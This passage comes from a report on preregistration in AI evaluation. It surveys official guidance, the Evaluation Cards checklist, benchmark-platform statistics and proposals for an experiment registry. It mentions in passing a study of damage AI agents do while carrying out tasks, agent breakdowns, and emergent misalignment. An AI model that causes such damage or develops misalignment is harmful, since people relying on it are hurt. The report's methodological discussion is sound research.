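A private plan can still contain good rules. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) studies the damage that AI agents do while carrying out tasks. It used four models to design and debug the study and reserved others for the confirmatory test, which applies the idea of a held-out test set to models. The plan prohibited checking any results on the reserved models beforehand and classified any later runs on the most advanced models as exploratory. The paper reports the results of its later runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in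 full but excludes them from every confirmatory total.

Following a preregistered rule can still limit what a study can conclude. The plan for one experiment in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) included an agent from a second company. In a pilot, that agent showed none of the breakdowns under study in 120 attempts, so the researchers dropped it, as their registered stopping rule required. The paper reports this as a deviation, although it followed the plan. More importantly, as the paper also acknowledges, the experiment could no longer show whether the result holds for an independent model.

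### Studies of people and studies of models

Researchers who study people using AI take most of their safeguards from medicine and psychology. The biology trial, for example, had an ethics board, an independent statistician who assigned the participants, and an outside committee that decided who counted as a regular attender. Studies that test only models usually have no outsiders in these roles.

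| | People using AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI being tested | May change during the study | Researchers can often fix the version |
| Missing data | People quit or skip sessions | Empty answers, refusals, failed sessions |
| Who draws out the AI's ability | The participants | The researchers, through prompts and tools |

According to METR, the biology trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Filing a plan adds almost nothing to such a budget, and most teams could not repeat a trial like this after a disappointing result.

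Researchers running human studies have trouble holding the AI constant. Participants in the biology trial gained access to GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The result therefore reflects a changing set of models, most of which companies had already begun to replace. Vaid, by contrast, fixed the version and settings of each OpenAI model in a file.

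The results of a human study also depend on the participants' skill with the model. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of failed experiments. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the greatest harm that the best models could enable. A registered plan can specify how much training participants receive, but it can't ensure that they get as much from a model as a determined expert would.

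## How far AI evaluators have adopted preregistration

Official guidance now often advises AI evaluators to plan a test before they run it, but seldom to file the plan where outsiders can check its date. An evaluator can follow such advice by keeping the plan private, by having an outside service date it without publishing it, or by publishing it. Outside dating and publication both give readers a date they can rely on, but only publication lets them notice missing results.

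### What official bodies recommend

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary. Under the draft, evaluators would define their objectives and select benchmarks, then run the tests, then analyze and report the results. The announcement does not mention preregistration. NIST invited comments until March 31 on important practices missing from the draft, so supporters of preregistration could propose it.

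The international network of government institutes wrote NAAIMES to complement the NIST draft with more specific advice for third-party evaluators. NAAIMES advises them to design a protocol, in effect a written plan, before they write the code and run the evaluation. Network members intend to agree on further practices, especially for testing AI agents.

The AI Security Institute came closer to preregistration in July 2026, when it advised evaluators to make clear which decision a test will inform, for whom, and "what results would actually change the next step". An evaluator who writes this down before testing has a decision threshold like the chemistry team's, and could publish it with almost no extra work.

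Canada's industry department, ISED, hosts guidance on disclosure titled *What information should AI evaluators share?* It proposes that evaluators "maximize transparency" by default and let others replicate their work where feasible. But a team could disclose everything about its final run and still leave readers unsure when it chose the threshold.

Researchers outside government have asked for more preregistration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent assessment of leading AI companies, cites both the medical editors' statement on trial registration and PREP-Eval, so the medical precedent is familiar to people who design AI audits. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, call a preregistration mandate "a viable avenue" for raising the share of AI findings that hold up. Under such a mandate, researchers would publicly record their predictions and planned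 experiments beforehand. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams worry that policymakers can't tell which AI risks deserve priority if too much of the research is unreliable.

One of their examples is "Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 economics paper that linked high public debt to slow growth. Supporters of spending cuts in Europe relied on it. Other researchers found missing data and calculation errors in the paper, and after correcting these they found no general trend. The case shows that an unreliable paper can affect policy, but publishing the data, rather than preregistering a plan, would have exposed the calculation errors. Cancer research is a better example for their argument. When the Center for Open Science set out to repeat 193 laboratory experiments, none of the original studies came with a protocol complete enough to follow, and the team could repeat only 50 of the experiments.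 Detailed plans filed at the start would have supplied much of the missing information.

| Source | Its own wording | What evaluators would have to produce |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | "preliminary best practices" | Objectives and a choice of benchmarks; no registration mentioned |
| NAAIMES | "designing the evaluation protocol" | A written plan |
| AI Security Institute | "what results would actually change the next step" | A stated decision rule |
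| ISED | "maximize transparency" | A full public report |
| Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams | "a preregistration mandate" | A public record before the experiment |

None of the government bodies in the table makes its advice binding.

### A checklist with two rounds of registration

The most detailed request for preregistration is in an appendix to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). It is a checklist of 32 items, most with several parts, written for a Delphi survey, in which experts judge a set of proposals over several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The survey belongs to Evals-consensus, an initiative to build agreement on evaluation practice. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, the initiative consults people from government, universities, industry and evaluation firms. David Manheim, who co-wrote the paper, is its head of methodology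 (Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*).

Developers of an evaluation would register once before they build it, and again before anyone runs it:

| When | What they would register | The chemistry team's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Before building the test | Scope, intended claims, type of access to the model, rules for selecting or excluding tasks | Drawing 1,600 questions at random from a bank of 6,000 |
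| Before running it | Hypotheses, methods and decision criteria | Replacing Alder 4 only if the whole interval is at or above four points |
| Before running it | Expected performance | Ruth's 70% forecast |
| Before running it | Which scores, subgroups and comparisons they will report | The primary measure and the scores by topic |

Most of the templates discussed earlier focus on the evaluation run, but a benchmark's builder can determine the result earlier by choosing the questions. Suppose a builder writes 1,000 questions and a current model answers 800 correctly. The builder keeps all 200 that the model missed and 100 that it got right. The model now scores 33% on the benchmark, although it answered 80% of the original questions correctly. A plan filed just before the official run would accurately list the 300 questions but omit the 700 discarded ones. Removing easy questions is a legitimate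 way to make a benchmark that separates strong models from one another, but it is misleading to present the 33% as a measure of the model's knowledge of the subject. Readers could detect this if the builder had registered the rule for selecting questions.

The second round of registration need not be fully public. Evaluators would "publicly register or commit a protocol", and a separate item covers "hashes of non-public preregistration". Other items cover departures from the plan and unreported evaluations. This makes the checklist much more specific and demanding than the government guidance. However, its items are only proposals to the experts, not evidence that the experts accepted them or that anyone follows them.

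### What evaluators actually file

In the same paper, Reuel and colleagues describe a platform they built to gather published information on 635 benchmarks, 5,816 models and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations. The platform has a field for a link to a preregistration. That field was filled in for 0.0% of the benchmarks, which means none of them, since a single link would have rounded to 0.2%.

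The registration field was empty for all 635 benchmarks, which shows that registrations are invisible in the places where people look up AI scores, but not how many exist. The platform collects most of its information automatically from leaderboards, model catalogs and summaries of benchmark papers, which apparently have no place for a registration link. A second field specific to the platform, for whether a benchmark is still maintained, was also empty for all 635, and according to the paper, developers fill that one in voluntarily. Also, a preregistration usually covers one team's use of a benchmark, while hundreds of teams may use the same benchmark.

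The platform's other figures are more informative because they concern details that every evaluator has. The randomness setting was missing for 93.9% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the limit on answer length was missing for 95.6%. For tests of agents, the fields for the evaluation plan and its limits were always empty. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported. The outsiders gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

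These gaps would weaken preregistration even if everyone adopted it, because a reader checks a plan by comparing it with the report. If the plan fixes a temperature of 1 and the report gives no temperature, the reader can't tell whether the team followed the plan.

The settings can greatly affect a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, one source on the platform reported a score of 76.4 for the model QwQ-32B and another reported 12.0. Chance can't produce a 64-point gap on a test of that size, so the two sources must have run or scored the test differently. Someone could cite the higher score to praise the model or the lower one to dismiss it.

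The figures also suggest that outside checks are far too rare to support the argument that open code makes preregistration unnecessary because anyone can rerun an AI experiment. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, although some reruns surely go unreported.

The preregistered studies in the previous section show that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Some of the clearest cases study papers rather than test models. Reuel and colleagues registered a protocol on OSF for the literature review behind their platform, in which they screened 748 papers and kept 52. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers misrepresent AI capabilities, is also registered on OSF.

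*Frontier Lag* has an unusually strict plan, which specified what the abstract would say if findings counted against the paper's claims. The authors therefore could not report an unwelcome result only in the main text. The paper also lists its deviations from the plan in a separate section. According to the paper, the registration was time-stamped before the manuscript went online as a preprint. This does not show whether the plan came before the first results, because authors post a manuscript after they have finished the analysis.

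Literature reviews probably lead in preregistration because reviewers inherited the habit from medicine. PRISMA, the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews, has a line where authors must give the registry and registration number or state that they did not register. Reuel and colleagues completed that line in their appendix, reporting a public OSF protocol but no registration number. AI conferences could add a similar line to their submission forms without asking anyone to review a plan.

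### Journals, conferences and a proposed registry

AI conferences and journals did not require preregistration in 2025, according to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams. They describe the NeurIPS preregistration workshops of 2020 and 2021 as small initiatives with few submissions. AI researchers can submit negative results to some venues, such as a NeurIPS workshop on the science of deep learning that ran a challenge to debunk common beliefs in the field. However, they have made no commitment beforehand and can still choose which results to submit.

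While a new journal for AI alignment research was being planned, someone asked the organizers whether it would accept papers based on their experimental setup instead of their results, as journals do with registered reports. One organizer replied that the editorial board would decide, but thought it a low priority because the journal would focus on theory and this would be like preregistering numerical work in mathematics. Another said there were no plans yet to publish replications of experiments.

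The comparison with mathematics is fair for proofs, since readers can check every step and the order in which the author thought of them is irrelevant. It is less convincing for experiments, which the journal also intends to publish when they inform theory. A researcher who tests a theory of how models represent goals on twelve models and reports only the three that fit has the same problem as a psychologist who measures twelve outcomes and reports only the ones that fit.

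In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher considered linking a registry to a journal. Researchers would submit a protocol to the registry, and the journal would guarantee publication whatever the result. Other teams could then avoid repeating failed experiments. Scher also suggested that automated researchers might one day combine thousands of small negative results that no person would have time to read.

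Much of Scher's post is about what could go wrong. A failed experiment is informative only if the team that ran it was competent. Suppose a safety technique has a 50% chance of working. A skilled team would fail to show an effect 20% of the time if the technique works and 95% of the time if it doesn't, so a failure lowers the chance that it works to 17%. For a careless team, the figures might be 80% and 98%, so a failure lowers the chance only to 45%, which is hardly worth publishing. A registry would therefore need reviewers, and Scher doubted that reviewing was the best use of their time.

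Researchers would also have to write up disappointing work for a journal that their colleagues might not respect, and enough of them would have to take part for the record to be useful. Scher concluded that the full scheme "doesn't seem like a very good idea" given its costs and chance of success. Scher preferred public encouragement from well-known researchers and small grants for writing up negative results.

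That verdict seems right about the journal but too pessimistic about registration. Most of the burden comes from reviewing and publishing the results. A team that only wants a dated plan can use OSF or AsPredicted, which already exist and need no reviewers. But it loses the guarantee of publication, which is much of the remedy for unpublished null results.

### Why so few evaluators register

AI research is growing unusually fast. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams count a 72% rise in annual publications in information and computer science between 2019 and 2024, compared with 20% in psychology. Researchers post preprints as soon as they have results. If a team waits, a rival may publish first or a newer model may make its paper look dated. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams concede that preregistration can add stress and lengthen projects, citing a survey in which researchers still recommended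 it.

An ordinary preregistration avoids the delay of peer review, and a team has to settle nearly all of the questions on an AsPredicted form before running a test anyway. But registering means the team can't leave any of them until after the test. For a researcher under pressure to publish something striking every few months, losing that option is probably a stronger deterrent than the time spent on the form.

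Outside testers may have only days with a new model before its release, so the UK institute writes its plans before access begins. It also advises evaluators to start with light testing and go deeper only if they see a signal. A plan can include that step if it states what counts as a signal.

Testers need to choose carefully the rule for when to run a full evaluation. If they require the model to solve at least three of 20 trial tasks, a model with a true success rate of 10% would qualify 32% of the time, so the testers would usually stop and report nothing alarming. If they required only one solved task, the same model would qualify 88% of the time. Testers who set the rule after seeing two successes could justify either stopping or continuing.

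Developers may resist public preregistration because they don't want rivals to know that a model exists or what it can do. An evaluator can address this by registering a test of "the developer's next general-purpose model" without a name or date, or by keeping the plan private for a time. The developer may also control whether the results are published, which is a harder problem. If the evaluator's contract requires the developer's permission to publish, readers of a public plan would at least know that a test was due, but the developer may object to the plan for that reason.

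Drug companies had similar reasons for secrecy, and registration became normal only when journal editors refused to consider unregistered trials. The editors could insist because the companies wanted their trials in leading journals. An AI developer can publish safety results in its own model report on the day of release, so no editor has comparable power over it. Governments that buy AI systems, or other large customers, could apply similar pressure by asking for a plan dated before the test. So far there is little demand for such plans. In a funding appeal for *PRML*, a format for timestamping evaluation plans, its developer argues that AI evaluation has no widely adopted and independently verifiable way to commit in advance. The appeal promotes a tool meant to fill that gap, but the tool has almost no users, which is consistent with the claim.

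Evaluators can keep dangerous tasks out of a public plan by publishing only a hash of them. Scher raised two subtler problems. If a registry leaves out dangerous topics, the gaps could show a novice where to look. And if researchers register a study and then withhold the result, their silence suggests they found something.

The worry about gaps applies less to evaluations of well-known dangers, because developers already announce that they test for biological and cyber risks. Scher also noted that the argument may be too broad, since it would count against any clear overview of the field. The worry about silence is more serious. An evaluator could state in the plan that it will give the detailed result only to the developer and a named government body, and will publish a short notice once they have it. Publishing the notice whatever the result, and always with the same wording, would keep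 it from revealing the result. The public would then know that the test took place and would have to rely on the government body for the rest.

Nobody requires AI evaluators to preregister. A researcher who gives people a drug or an online questionnaire normally needs approval from an ethics board, which asks for a protocol. A test that involves only a model needs no such approval, so many AI evaluators never have to write a protocol for anyone else. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams acknowledge that a mandate would need publishing venues and reviewers to agree. A funder could act alone, for example by paying the last part of a grant once the team has posted both the plan and the results. Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand, and for that reason their platform leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration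 systems. Evaluation software could remove most of the work of preregistering, since it already reads the model, prompt and settings from a file that it could timestamp before the first run.

Some findings, such as emergent misalignment, are made by accident. If every AI study needed a plan, researchers would only write the plans for these findings afterwards. Scher also wondered whether a public registry would draw researchers toward the same ideas, although it might equally keep them from all starting with the same bad idea.

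A low rate of registration across all AI research is partly appropriate. The rate matters for claims that someone will act on, such as a developer's statement that its model falls below a danger threshold or a company's claim that its new model outperforms a rival's. The people making those claims know the question before they run the test, and they usually have a stake in the result.
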